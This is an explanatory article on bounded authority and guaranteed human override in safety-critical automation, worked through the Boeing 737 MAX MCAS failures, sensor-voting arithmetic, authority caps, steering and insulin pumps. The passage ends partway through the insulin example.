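# Bounded authority and guaranteed override in safety-critical automation

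## What it takes for a person to prevail over an automatic system

Automation is safety-critical when its errors can injure people, as with an airliner's autopilot, a car's braking computer, or the system that controls a chemical reactor's temperature. Engineers expect such systems to make mistakes. A sensor can break, or the software may not be written to handle a situation, and the system then immediately does the wrong thing. One design principle for dealing with this is bounded authority, which limits the effect the automation can have, however wrong its logic. Another is guaranteed override, which means that a person can always oppose the automation or stop it. Developers of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools, accounts or machines, face a similar problem when they let an agent spend money or move equipment.

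To prevail over an automatic system, a person needs a stop switch, enough remaining control to undo any damage the system has done, and enough time to undo it.

### From sensor to controlled system

In a car with cruise control, a sensor measures the car's speed. A computer compares it with the speed the driver chose and works out how much more or less power the car needs. A motor opens or closes the throttle, the car speeds up or slows down, and the sensor measures the new speed. Engineers call the motor an actuator, the part that turns a command into a physical effect, and the whole arrangement a control loop.

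The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a hazard analysis method, includes a general diagram of a control loop. The controller consists of a control algorithm, which selects the action, and a process model, which is the controller's current picture of the thing it controls. Sensor feedback updates the model. Bug-free software can still issue a dangerous command if the model is wrong, for instance if it has the car in Park when the car is in Reverse. A bad sensor is one common cause of such an error.

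A person can intervene in the control loop at several points. The driver can change the set speed, which gives the computer a new target but leaves it in control. She can also switch the cruise control off, or press the brake, which acts on the car without going through the faulty computer. In a larger installation, an operator may also be able to reject a suspect sensor and select another, or cut power to the actuator so that the computer's commands no longer move it. The later in the loop a person intervenes, the less of it she has to diagnose. An operator who cuts power to a valve motor does not need to know whether the sensor, the software or the wiring was at fault.

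*Authority* is how much an automatic system can affect what it controls, in size, speed and total. An *override* is a human action that prevents, opposes or changes what the automation is doing while the automation is still on. A *disconnect* switches the automation off or cuts it from its actuator. A *safe state* is a condition in which the controlled system can remain without causing harm, such as a stopped machine or a shut-down reactor. A car can reach a safe state at the roadside, but an airliner in flight has none within reach. After a disconnect, the pilots must still fly the aircraft, in whatever condition the automation left it.

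In the handbook's diagrams, the person sits above the automation and the automation above the physical equipment, and each level has authority over the one below. An arrow from person to machine means only that someone built a way to send the command, and the machine may not obey it. The diagrams can also show two controllers that send conflicting commands to one component, with nothing in the design to detect or resolve the conflict. According to the European regulator EASA's *NPA No 18-2006* (2006), before a 1994 crash at Nagoya, Japan, the crew and the autopilot took conflicting actions that put the aircraft out of trim. When an aircraft is out of trim, the tail pushes the nose up or down unless the pilots hold a steady force against it.

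### Two conditions for a successful correction

The person must have enough control left. Write H for the largest effect the person can still produce against the automation, and M for the largest effect the automation can produce, including everything it has already done. The condition is

H > M

If an automatic system's small moves add up and nobody undoes them, M grows with each move while H stays the same. The earlier moves are easy to overlook because a system that moves in small steps looks weak next to a person.

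The correction must also arrive in time:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < safety margin ÷ rate at which the automation uses it up

The right-hand side is only an estimate of the time to harm, since the rate is seldom constant. If the rate is growing, the person has less time than estimated.

An invented example illustrates each condition separately. A tank overflows when its level rises 100 cm above normal. The level sensor sticks at a low reading, so the controller opens the inlet valve and the level rises by 5 cm per minute, which leaves 100 ÷ 5 = 20 minutes until overflow. An operator needs 6 minutes to notice the problem, 4 to decide what is wrong and 2 to walk to a drain valve, which alone would lower the level by 8 cm per minute. She opens it at minute 12, when the level is 60 cm above normal and 40 cm below overflow. With both valves open, the level falls by 3 cm per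 minute and returns to normal 20 minutes later.

If sludge half-blocks the drain so that it removes only 4 cm per minute, the level keeps rising by 1 cm per minute even though she responds just as promptly. Her override delays the overflow by 32 minutes, to minute 52, but doesn't prevent it. The delay would be worth using to operate a disconnect, such as a hand valve on the inlet pipe. If the drain instead removes 15 cm per minute but the inlet fills the tank at 10, the tank overflows at minute 10, two minutes before she arrives, and a bigger drain would not help. A slower inlet would help in both cases, which is one reason engineers work so hard to limit what the automation can do.

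Aviation law includes the time condition as an assumption. *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, the American airworthiness rule for autopilots and related systems, prohibits the equipment from creating hazardous deviations in the flight path, even when it malfunctions, but "assumes that the pilot begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time". If pilots in a confusing cockpit need longer than the designer considers reasonable, the aircraft can comply with the rule and still fail the condition.

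### MCAS as first certified

Both conditions are easiest to see in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the airliner on 8 March 2017. Two crashed within about two years, killing 346 people on board. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed technical design flaws, faulty assumptions about pilots' responses, and management failures at both Boeing and the FAA.

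The central component was flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX has larger engines than the 737 before it, and they sit higher and farther forward. The FAA (2020) explained that this made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in a few unusual situations, such as a very tight turn or the approach to a stall. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep for it to keep lifting properly. When this angle passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small movable wing at the tail, to push the nose down. A pilot who was pulling back then felt the heavier column that the rules require. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, and it started without any action from the pilot. Boeing could not simply remove it, because without it or a comparable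 system the aircraft would not have met the handling rules.

The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose, and two flight control computers. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigation agency, only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, and it used only the vane on its own side. One faulty vane was therefore enough to activate MCAS. MCAS then drove the electric motor that positions the stabilizer, moving the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second by up to 2.5 degrees per command, so each command could last about nine seconds.

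The pilots could override the stabilizer with thumb switches on the control wheels, which stopped or reversed it, or disconnect power from its motor with a pair of cutout switches on the centre console. They could also pull on the column, which raises the nose through a separate pair of tail surfaces, the elevators. On earlier 737s, pulling on the column also interrupted any nose-down movement of the stabilizer. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing inhibited that interruption whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back, the most instinctive reaction to a dropping nose, therefore no longer stopped the stabilizer movement that was causing the drop.

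When a pilot released the thumb switch, MCAS reset, and if the measured angle was still high five seconds later, it issued another nose-down command. KNKT found that Boeing had assumed pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft to neutral trim before letting go. With a faulty sensor, the measured angle stayed high whatever the pilots did, so each use of the override reset MCAS to activate again. Each command moved the stabilizer by the full amount from its current position. In the terms used above, only the stabilizer's mechanical limit bounded M.

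Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then modified it for high angles of attack at low speed. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, described a change from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one, and asked whether poor communication during certification was partly why nobody dealt with the consequences.

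### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar fitted a replacement left angle-of-attack vane to a Lion Air 737 MAX. Its readings were off by 21 degrees, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew used the cutout switches and continued to Jakarta. The FAA later took this flight as evidence that an average crew with no prior awareness of the fault could handle it, but this was only one crew, and the next crew did not manage it. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS.

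The aircraft left Jakarta as flight 610 on the morning of 29 October and hit the sea about eleven minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. KNKT's second-by-second record serves much like a measurement of the control condition. It gives the stabilizer's position on a cockpit scale where one unit is one degree and zero is the full nose-down limit. For a little over five minutes, the captain countered each of some twenty MCAS activations by trimming back with his thumb switch, which kept the recorded positions between about 4.5 and 6.3 units. His switch moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. Eight seconds of his trimming took it from 4.67 to 6.27 units, or 0.2 units per second, against 0.27 for MCAS.

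The captain then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed back in shorter bursts. Over the last 54 seconds, MCAS ran for about 24 seconds and the first officer trimmed against it for about 10. The stabilizer went from 5.4 units to 0.3, while the first officer's pull on the column rose from 65 pounds to 93. So the column did not have enough authority to overcome MCAS, but the thumb switch did, provided that a pilot used it fully after every activation.

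Boeing had reasoned that pulling the column would be enough on its own, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*. The newspaper also described a December 2018 simulator test in which investigators and Boeing found the column "too heavy" to move after just two uncountered activations. This account is second-hand, relayed from The Seattle Times, but it is consistent with the forces in the flight record and with the arithmetic, since two commands of the maximum size would reduce 5.4 units to 0.4.

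The end of the flight also shows how rough the estimate of time to harm can be. Eight seconds before the data recording stopped, the captain's altimeter showed 3,200 feet and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. Dividing that altitude by the descent rate gives at most 19 seconds. The crew had less than half that because the descent was still steepening. Thirteen seconds before that reading, the rate had been only about 1,920 feet per minute.

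Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Again one vane gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* quotes the Ethiopian investigators' final report of December 2022, which named those inputs as the single probable cause. The NTSB, their American counterpart, disagreed. It held that the vane had broken off after hitting a foreign object, most likely a bird, and it wanted the crew's handling of the emergency listed among the causes. Neither objection excuses the design, because a bird strike is an ordinary event and should not be able to leave pilots struggling against an automatic system for control of the tail.

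### What the FAA found wrong

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and kept it grounded until November 2020. In its review that month, the FAA identified seven safety issues throughout the control loop, including the human part.

| FAA item | Issue | Where in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | False data from a single angle-of-attack sensor activated MCAS | Sensor |
| 2 | Releasing the trim switch reset MCAS, which then repeated its command | Computer |
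| 3 | Repeated fixed-size commands put the stabilizer beyond what the elevators could counter | Authority |
| 4 | Crews could not manage the stabilizer and the many other cockpit effects of one failed sensor | Person |
| 5 | The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | Feedback to the person |
| 6 | An extremely remote computer fault could also drive the stabilizer and demand timely pilot action | Computer |
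| 7 | A repair shop miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, and later checks missed it | Sensor maintenance |

Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors, limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, and allows only one activation per high-angle event. The FAA required for item 3 that a mistaken activation leave the crew able to control the aircraft with basic piloting techniques, which is the control condition in regulatory language. Its requirement for items 4 and 6 is stricter than the time condition, because safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system may not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

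## Checking inputs before automation acts on them

The original MCAS acted on readings from a single vane, and in both crashes those readings were wrong. A computer can only check a reading against other evidence, such as the condition of the wiring, a second sensor, or how the sensor should behave at that point in the flight.

### Failures the electronics can and cannot see

On the 737 MAX, each angle-of-attack vane sends its position to an air data unit on its own side of the aircraft. The unit passes the value to both flight control computers, with a label indicating whether it is valid. A broken wire or short circuit disturbs the electrical signal in a way the unit can detect, so the unit does not label the value as valid. The FAA calls this condition "detected failed".

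When a vane is bent, its wiring still works and the sensor correctly reports the vane's position, but that position no longer matches the airflow. The unit still labels the number valid. The FAA calls this "valid erroneous" data. A miscalibrated vane, like the one on the Lion Air aircraft, produces the same kind of error. So does a sensor whose vane has been knocked off by a bird. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the FAA rule that set out the changes each grounded aircraft needed, explains that a counterweight inside the sensor then falls and produces a high reading. Both crashes involved valid erroneous data, so better monitoring of the circuits would not have prevented either.

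### Comparing two vanes

The revised software handles the readings in four steps.

1. Each flight control computer receives the left and right readings by separate paths. The left reading does not travel through the left computer to reach the right one.
2. If both readings carry the valid label and the flaps are up, the computer works out the difference between them.
3. If the difference stays above 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computer switches off MCAS for the rest of the flight. It also switches off the Speed Trim System, the older function to which MCAS belongs, which moves the stabilizer as airspeed changes. Warning lights tell the crew, and the aircraft may not leave on another flight until mechanics repair it.
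4. If the difference is 5.5 degrees or less, the computer takes the two readings and its own previous output, discards the highest and the lowest of the three, and gives MCAS the one in the middle. The output starts at zero.

Two working vanes seldom give exactly the same reading, because each has electrical and mechanical tolerances and the air can briefly flow differently past the two sides of the nose. Boeing set the limit on their disagreement at 5.5 degrees to allow for both effects. A much smaller limit would switch MCAS off in ordinary flight, and a much larger one would let it act on a badly wrong reading. The Lion Air vane's 21-degree error was nearly four times the limit.

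The message that tells pilots the vanes disagree has a higher threshold, appearing only when the readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. A steady difference of 7 degrees would therefore disable MCAS without triggering that message, although the crew would still get the Speed Trim System warning lights.

### Choosing the middle value

An error smaller than 5.5 degrees passes the comparison. Boeing added the middle-value step mainly to handle a vane whose signal swings back and forth within that limit. In the invented example below, the right vane is accurate and the left one swings 5 degrees above and below the right vane's reading. The last column shows what a plain average would have given.

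| Step | Left vane (swinging) | Right vane (accurate) | Previous output | New output | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8.5 |

The average swings with the bad vane, while the middle value stays at 4. When the true angle rises to 6 at step 5, the output lags by one step because the faulty reading is low. The output always lies between the two vane readings, so as long as they pass the comparison, it stays within 5.5 degrees of the accurate reading.

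The method also prevents one vane from activating MCAS by itself. The middle of three numbers can exceed a threshold only if at least two of them do. If the previous output was below the threshold, both vane readings must be above it.

A fixed error is harder to remove. MCAS still activates on time if one vane always reads 5 degrees too high, because it waits for the accurate vane, but if one always reads 5 degrees too low, MCAS waits for that vane and activates 5 degrees late. Some commenters on the draft rule raised this problem, and others feared that the algorithm might diverge or start an oscillation of its own. The FAA replied that it had tested the software with offsets of up to 5.5 degrees and found it safe, and that tests with an oscillating input had caused neither divergence nor a new oscillation.

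### Continuing on one vane

When the electronics have detected a failed circuit, the computer skips the comparison and the middle-value step, and MCAS continues with the one valid reading. MCAS switches off, however, when two valid readings disagree, because at least one is wrong and the computer cannot determine which. After a detected failure, the computer can identify which vane to ignore and has no evidence that the other is wrong.

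For the rest of that flight, though, MCAS again depends on one vane. Several commenters, including the British Airline Pilots Association (BALPA) and Turkey's aviation authority, asked that MCAS not remain available after certain sensor failures. The FAA answered that a second, undetected failure on the same flight was extremely improbable. It added that even then MCAS would activate only once, and the pilots could control the aircraft with the column alone. The second argument is stronger because it holds even if a second failure is more likely than the FAA estimated.

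The two flight control computers also check each other's stabilizer commands, because a computer can mishandle good readings. For this check, the standby computer switches to the same data as the active one, so a difference points to a computing error rather than a faulty vane. If one computer's commands differ from the other's calculation for a cumulative one second, the other computer blocks them. Fehrm (2020), in *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, noted that a check this late in the process catches processing errors as well as bad sensors. The check can also raise false alarms. During test flights, a warning light came on only because the two computers were using different input data, and Boeing had to revise the software.

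### The arithmetic of voting

A channel is a sensor together with the electronics that interpret its signal. A channel used to detect hazards can miss a real hazard or report one that isn't there. In a chemical plant, a false report may cause a spurious trip, which is an unnecessary automatic shutdown. Voting rules combine several channels, and each rule trades one of these errors against the other.

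Let p be the chance that a channel misses a real danger, and q the chance that it raises a false alarm during a given period. Assume for now that the channels fail independently.

Under one-out-of-two voting, the system acts if either channel reports danger. If each channel independently misses a danger with probability p and gives a false report with probability q, the system misses a danger only when both channels do, with probability p². It acts needlessly when either channel gives a false report, with probability 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q².

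Two-out-of-two voting requires both channels to report danger. The system misses a danger if either channel does, with probability 2p − p², and acts needlessly only if both falsely report one, with probability q².

With two-out-of-three voting, the system misses a danger if at least two channels miss it. There are three ways for exactly two channels to miss it, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three miss it with probability p³. The system therefore misses the danger with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³. The same reasoning gives a probability of 3q² − 2q³ for needless action.

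With p and q both at 1%, the results are:

| Voting rule | Missed, per 10,000 real dangers | Needless actions, per 10,000 periods without danger |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 100 | 100 |
| One-out-of-two | 1 | 199 |
| Two-out-of-two | 199 | 1 |
| Two-out-of-three | 3 | 3 |

A second channel therefore does not always improve safety. Under two-out-of-two voting, it almost doubles the number of missed dangers. That can be acceptable if false activations do more harm than missed ones, as with MCAS. False activations brought down two aircraft, whereas a missed activation only leaves the control column too light. Two-out-of-two voting therefore suits MCAS, and the revised version uses it by requiring both vanes to pass the threshold.

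In a shutdown system for a chemical reactor, by contrast, a missed danger is usually worse than a needless trip, since it may mean an explosion. One-out-of-two voting gives the fewest misses, but it trips needlessly about twice as often as a single channel. Adding a third channel and requiring two to agree raises the misses from 1 to 3 and cuts the needless trips from 199 to 3. This is a good trade where an unneeded shutdown is expensive or itself risky.

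### Losing the function when sensors disagree

The Families of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 and BALPA argued to the FAA that three channels have another advantage. A computer with two vanes can detect a disagreement but cannot identify the faulty vane, whereas with three it can discard the outlier and keep working. On this view, Boeing's comparison fixes one problem but creates another, because a single bent vane now disables a function that Boeing installed to meet the handling rules, possibly just before the pilots enter the kind of manoeuvre it was for.

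The FAA based its reply on its regulations, which require a system to survive any single failure only if the aircraft needs it for continued safe flight and landing. The agency compared MCAS to an engine. A twin-engined airliner meets every rule with both engines running, but after one fails it only has to be able to continue and land safely on the other. Without MCAS, a pilot at a high angle of attack feels a lighter column but still has control and can push forward to lower the nose. Fehrm agreed, describing both MCAS and Speed Trim as useful but unnecessary for flying the aircraft.

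The reply is convincing for MCAS, because the function matters only at angles of attack that an airliner should never reach in normal flight. It would not apply to a function that must always work. For example, switching off an aircraft's only means of pitch control because two sensors disagreed would be worse than most sensor errors.

Some commenters proposed giving each computer its own vane and letting the pilots switch between computers. The FAA rejected this because it would have removed the comparison between vanes, allowed one bad vane to activate MCAS again, and probably added to the pilots' workload when they might have little time to react.

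### When sensors fail together

The figures in the table assume that channels fail independently, but real channels have much in common, so one event can disable several at once. This is called a common-cause failure. For example, ice can block every sensor on an aircraft's nose, and a mistake in a repair manual can introduce a fault into every sensor that a workshop services.

A simple model treats a fraction β of each channel's failures as events that strike all the channels together. The chance that a one-out-of-two system misses a danger is then approximately

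βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p at 1% and β at 10%, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 11 misses per 10,000 dangers instead of 1. For two-out-of-three voting, the figure rises from 3 to about 12. The shared term accounts for 10 of the misses in each case, and adding channels does not reduce it. Reducing β to 1% lowers the two figures to about 2 and 4. Once a system has two or three channels, engineers therefore gain more by making them less alike, with separate wiring, different sensor types or different maintenance crews, than by installing another copy. Shared failures can also make voting select a wrong reading, as when two of three vanes freeze at the same angle and outvote the one that still works.

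The two vanes on the 737 MAX are the same type and are exposed to the same birds. If birds broke off one vane and then the other, the first break would disable MCAS. If they broke both off at once, each counterweight would fall and both sensors would show similar high angles, so the comparison would not detect the fault. The FAA considered simultaneous, matching damage even less likely than two separate failures on one flight, but gave no probability for either. It again relied on the limit of one activation to cover this case.

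Repairs are another common cause, and the Lion Air vane had left a workshop with its error undetected. The FAA reported that the repair manual for the sensor now includes a final independent check for such a bias. Before returning each grounded aircraft to service, airlines also had to test both its vanes, using a fixture that holds the vane in position while a mechanic checks the reading.

### A further source of angle-of-attack data

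The 2020 comparison protects the stabilizer, but a bad vane can still corrupt the airspeed and altitude on the pilots' displays and set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. To reduce this burden on the crew, the European regulator, EASA, asked Boeing to consider a third sensor, according to FlightGlobal, and Boeing decided against it after studying the feasibility. EASA accepted that the 737's old system architecture would make adding a third sensor a major engineering task, and acknowledged that there was "no formal requirement" for one. It settled for better monitoring of the two existing vanes and a switch for the crew to choose the source of air data.

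Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check whether each angle-of-attack vane behaves as it physically should. As the aircraft lifts off, a working vane should swing briefly to a high angle, then settle near zero as speed builds. A vane hit by a bird may jump to a very high angle and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice. When a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and an alert tells the pilots whether the left or right vane has failed. A separate switch lets them silence a false stick shaker.

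These monitors can identify which vane is wrong, which addresses the main weakness of comparing two vanes. In the FAA's terms, they turn some valid erroneous readings into detected failures. They also test each vane separately, so they could reject two vanes that broke in the same way, which a comparison would pass. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every angle-of-attack sensor failure they found. That is encouraging, but it is the manufacturer's own assessment, and a search for past failures doesn't show how often the monitors would reject a healthy vane.

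American law now requires the system. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), Congress tied the deadlines to certification of the largest model, the 737-10. Starting one year after that certification, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX without a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" or an equivalent. Starting three years after it, no MAX may fly without one. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reported the certification on 20 October 2026, so the deadlines fall in October 2027 and October 2029. EASA and Transport Canada had not finished their own reviews by early December 2026, but Johnsson and Slutsken (2026), in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*, described both as in the final stages. Transport Canada expected to finish in early 2027.

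## Limits on how far and how fast automation can act

Sensor checks keep most bad readings from reaching the automation, but a few will get through. The harm then depends on how far and how quickly the automation can move its actuator. An authority cap is a built-in limit on this movement that the system cannot exceed, whatever its logic commands.

### Working out a size cap

The control condition, H > M, requires only that the person can cancel the automation's effect. A pilot who needs her whole pull on the column just to hold the nose level has nothing left for climbing over a hill. Designers therefore set aside a reserve, R, for manoeuvring and allow the automation no more than the rest:

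M ≤ H − R

In a hypothetical aircraft, a full pull on the column offsets 6 degrees of nose-down stabilizer. The pilot needs the equivalent of 2 degrees for manoeuvring, and the aircraft may already be 1 degree out of trim when the automation starts. The cap on the automation's nose-down movement is therefore 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 degrees. The 6-degree figure has to be based on the pull a tired pilot can sustain in the least favourable flight condition, which may be well below what the column allows in theory.

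An actuator's full travel is a poor guide to a safe cap. On the 737NG, the generation before the MAX, the stabilizer moves through about 17 degrees, according to Satcom Guru's blog post *stabilizer trim* (2018). A single MCAS command of 2.5 degrees is about 15% of that range. But when the Lion Air first officer stopped fully countering MCAS, the stabilizer was 5.4 degrees from its nose-down limit, so one command could use up 46% of the remaining nose-down travel.

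Where the designer puts the cap also matters. A post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, *From Boeing presentation to Congressional Hearing page 16 of 45*, transcribes a Boeing slide that places the 2.5-degree limit in a table inside the MCAS software. If the transcription is right, the limit restrained MCAS when a sensor was wrong, but it could not be relied on if the computer malfunctioned. A mechanical stop, or a motor that cannot turn any faster, works in both cases.

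### Adding a limit on speed

MCAS moves the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so its largest command takes 9.3 seconds, and a pilot who reacts sooner can stop it partway. The Joint Authorities Technical Review described how the original safety argument took this into account. FAA guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognize a malfunction and three more to react. In those four seconds the stabilizer moves 1.08 degrees, which the designers assumed a pilot could easily overcome.

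The movement a pilot has to deal with is whichever of these is smaller:

- the size cap
- the rate × the time she takes to respond

A rate cap therefore protects the pilot only if she responds about as quickly as the designer expected, while a size cap works even if she does nothing. Halving the motor's speed would double her time to respond, but if she did nothing, the stabilizer would still end up in the same place.

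A test can also understate the problem if it assumes too low a speed. One American rule requires an aircraft to remain controllable after three seconds of unwanted trim movement. The MAX test used 0.2 degrees per second, the speed of the pilots' trim switches with the flaps up, so it covered an error of 0.6 degrees. At MCAS's speed, the error would have been 0.81 degrees. The panel pointed out that a failure could move the stabilizer at the higher speed, and recommended that the FAA reconsider whether three seconds was suitable for automatic trim systems.

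The computer has to request the faster speed. One processor determines whether MCAS should run, and a second sends the signal that switches the motor to the faster setting. That signal also prevents a pull on the column from stopping the stabilizer. In the revised software, according to the FAA, the second processor sends the signal only if the autopilot is off and the flaps are up, so a fault in the first processor is less likely to cause either effect.

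### How MCAS's authority grew

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the original version of MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, much less than the later version could. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the G-force, the load that a pilot feels in a tight turn, were above set values. Boeing had already fitted a system of the same name to the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker. The tanker's version had limited power to lower the nose, and pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the stick.

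Test pilots then found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's programme leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS work at those speeds and raised its maximum command to 2.5 degrees, just over four times the original. The Joint Authorities panel described the change as an extension to low speed and "1g", the load felt in ordinary level flight. MCAS therefore no longer needed a high G-force to activate. Under the original conditions, a faulty vane alone should not have been able to activate it in level flight.

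The larger cap also made the pilot's reaction time matter much more. This table assumes that both versions move the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second:

| Seconds before the pilot stops the movement | Movement with a 0.6-degree cap | Movement with a 2.5-degree cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 2.50 |

With the smaller cap, the movement ends after 2.2 seconds, before the designers expected a pilot to respond. With the larger cap, a pilot who takes ten seconds to respond faces more than twice the error of one who takes four.

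The panel found that Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS covered revision C of the software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The panel saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of MCAS after revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the low-speed values therefore needed no new analysis.

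Boeing told the House Committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA of the wider operating range, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded MCAS during certification flights. The panel, however, found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the expansion. Both accounts can be true, but watching MCAS work properly in flight would not have shown FAA staff what it would do with a broken vane.

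Boeing considered the broken-vane case. The slide on PPRuNe rates an unintended activation of up to 2.5 degrees as "major" in normal flight, because the pilot could counter it with the elevators alone. In more extreme conditions, the rating rises one step to "hazardous". Failures with worse ratings must be rarer. For the hazardous case, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, its estimate of the chance of being outside normal flight. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would therefore meet a limit of 1 in 10 million.

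The Joint Authorities panel objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run. The multiplication also treats the two events as independent, but a system that wrongly pushes the nose down can take the aircraft out of normal flight.

Boeing recorded some warnings only in internal documents. In its records of the MCAS requirements, it noted that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to stop a runaway stabilizer in a simulator had found the result catastrophic. The House Committee found this passage virtually unchanged in versions from 2015 to 2018, although the cap on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer had quadrupled in between. At a review in June 2016, Boeing staff discussed MCAS activating on a falsely high angle-of-attack reading. They decided against a redesign because other systems would also react to the fault and MCAS was "small in comparison".

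### A limit on the total

The revised software keeps the maximum of 2.5 degrees for a single activation. Its new *maximum command limit* applies to the total, in case MCAS somehow activates repeatedly despite the other changes. As the FAA describes it:

1. The computer records the stabilizer's position when MCAS first activates.
2. It keeps comparing the present position with that reference.
3. If the difference reaches a set value, the computer switches off MCAS and the Speed Trim System for the rest of the flight. The pilots do not have to do anything.

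Boeing set the limit so that the pilots could still hold level flight with the column alone, without using the trim or cutout switches. Given the other changes, the FAA does not expect the limit ever to take effect, and describes it as an additional level of safety.

In the invented aircraft with a 3-degree cap, suppose the stabilizer is at 5.4 when MCAS first activates. One full command takes it to 2.9. The pilot trims back only as far as 3.9, and MCAS activates again. If the cap applied only to each command, the stabilizer would go to 1.4. The total limit stops it at 2.4, which is 3 degrees from the reference.

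The reference cannot stay fixed for a whole flight, because the correct trim position shifts as the aircraft changes speed and burns fuel. The computer therefore resets it after one continuous minute with the autopilot on, or after five continuous minutes of manual flight below the angle at which MCAS activates. Presumably, the pilots or the autopilot will have put the aircraft back in trim by then.

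A slow fault could violate that assumption. For example, it could move the stabilizer 1 degree nose-down, stop for just over five minutes, and then repeat the cycle. If nobody retrims the aircraft, each new reference includes the previous error. After four cycles, the stabilizer is 4 degrees out of position, but the computer has never measured a difference of more than 1 degree.

On the MAX, MCAS seems unlikely to cause a slow stabilizer drift that goes uncorrected. A pilot flying by hand would have to hold a growing pull for more than twenty minutes without trimming it away, and MCAS returns the stabilizer to its earlier position once the angle of attack falls. An autopilot could hide a slow drift more easily, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that automation can mask failures, but that drift would need another cause because MCAS does not run with the autopilot on.

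A limit measured from a reference that can reset is safer if the reference resets only on evidence that the system is back in balance, such as a control column that needs almost no force. Designers could also add a second, wider limit measured from a position that never resets.

### Steering

A lane-keeping system uses a camera to find the lane markings and a motor to turn the steering. A cap on lateral (sideways) acceleration suits it better than a cap on steering angle, because the effect of a given angle depends heavily on speed. If a car with 2.8 metres between its axles turns its front wheels by 1 degree, then, ignoring tyre slip, it accelerates sideways at about 0.6 m/s² at 36 km/h and about 5.6 m/s² at 108 km/h, which is nine times as much at three times the speed. A cap on lateral acceleration permits less steering as the car goes faster.

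Even a low cap on sideways acceleration leaves the driver little time to correct a fault. Suppose a car is in the middle of its lane, with 0.85 metres to spare on each side, and a fault steers it sideways at the maximum allowed acceleration of 1 m/s². The car reaches the line in 1.3 seconds. If a second cap makes the acceleration build up over one second, the driver has about 1.8 seconds. The extra half second is useful, but she still needs to have her hands on the wheel.

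The acceleration cap also depends on an accurate speed reading. If the speed sensor reads 36 km/h when the car is doing 108, the computer will allow nine times the intended acceleration. A cap on the motor's torque, or turning force, does not rely on that reading. The tyres resist more strongly as the cornering force increases, so a weak motor can turn them only a limited amount, and a driver can overpower it by hand.

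### Insulin

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin estimates the glucose level of a person with diabetes, and a program adjusts the insulin that a pump delivers. Insulin lowers glucose, and too much can leave the person unconscious. Stopping the pump prevents further doses but does not remove insulin already delivered. The only way to counter that insulin is to raise the glucose level, usually by eating sugar.

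A *maximum basal rate* limits how quickly the program can deliver background insulin. Suppose a woman needs 1 unit per hour, her pump's maximum is 3 units per hour, and each unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL (these figures are invented, not medical settings). Her true level is 120 mg/dL, but the sensor sticks at a high reading, so the pump delivers the maximum, 2 units per hour more than she needs. After four hours she has received 8 extra units, enough to lower her glucose by 400 mg/dL if nothing opposed them.

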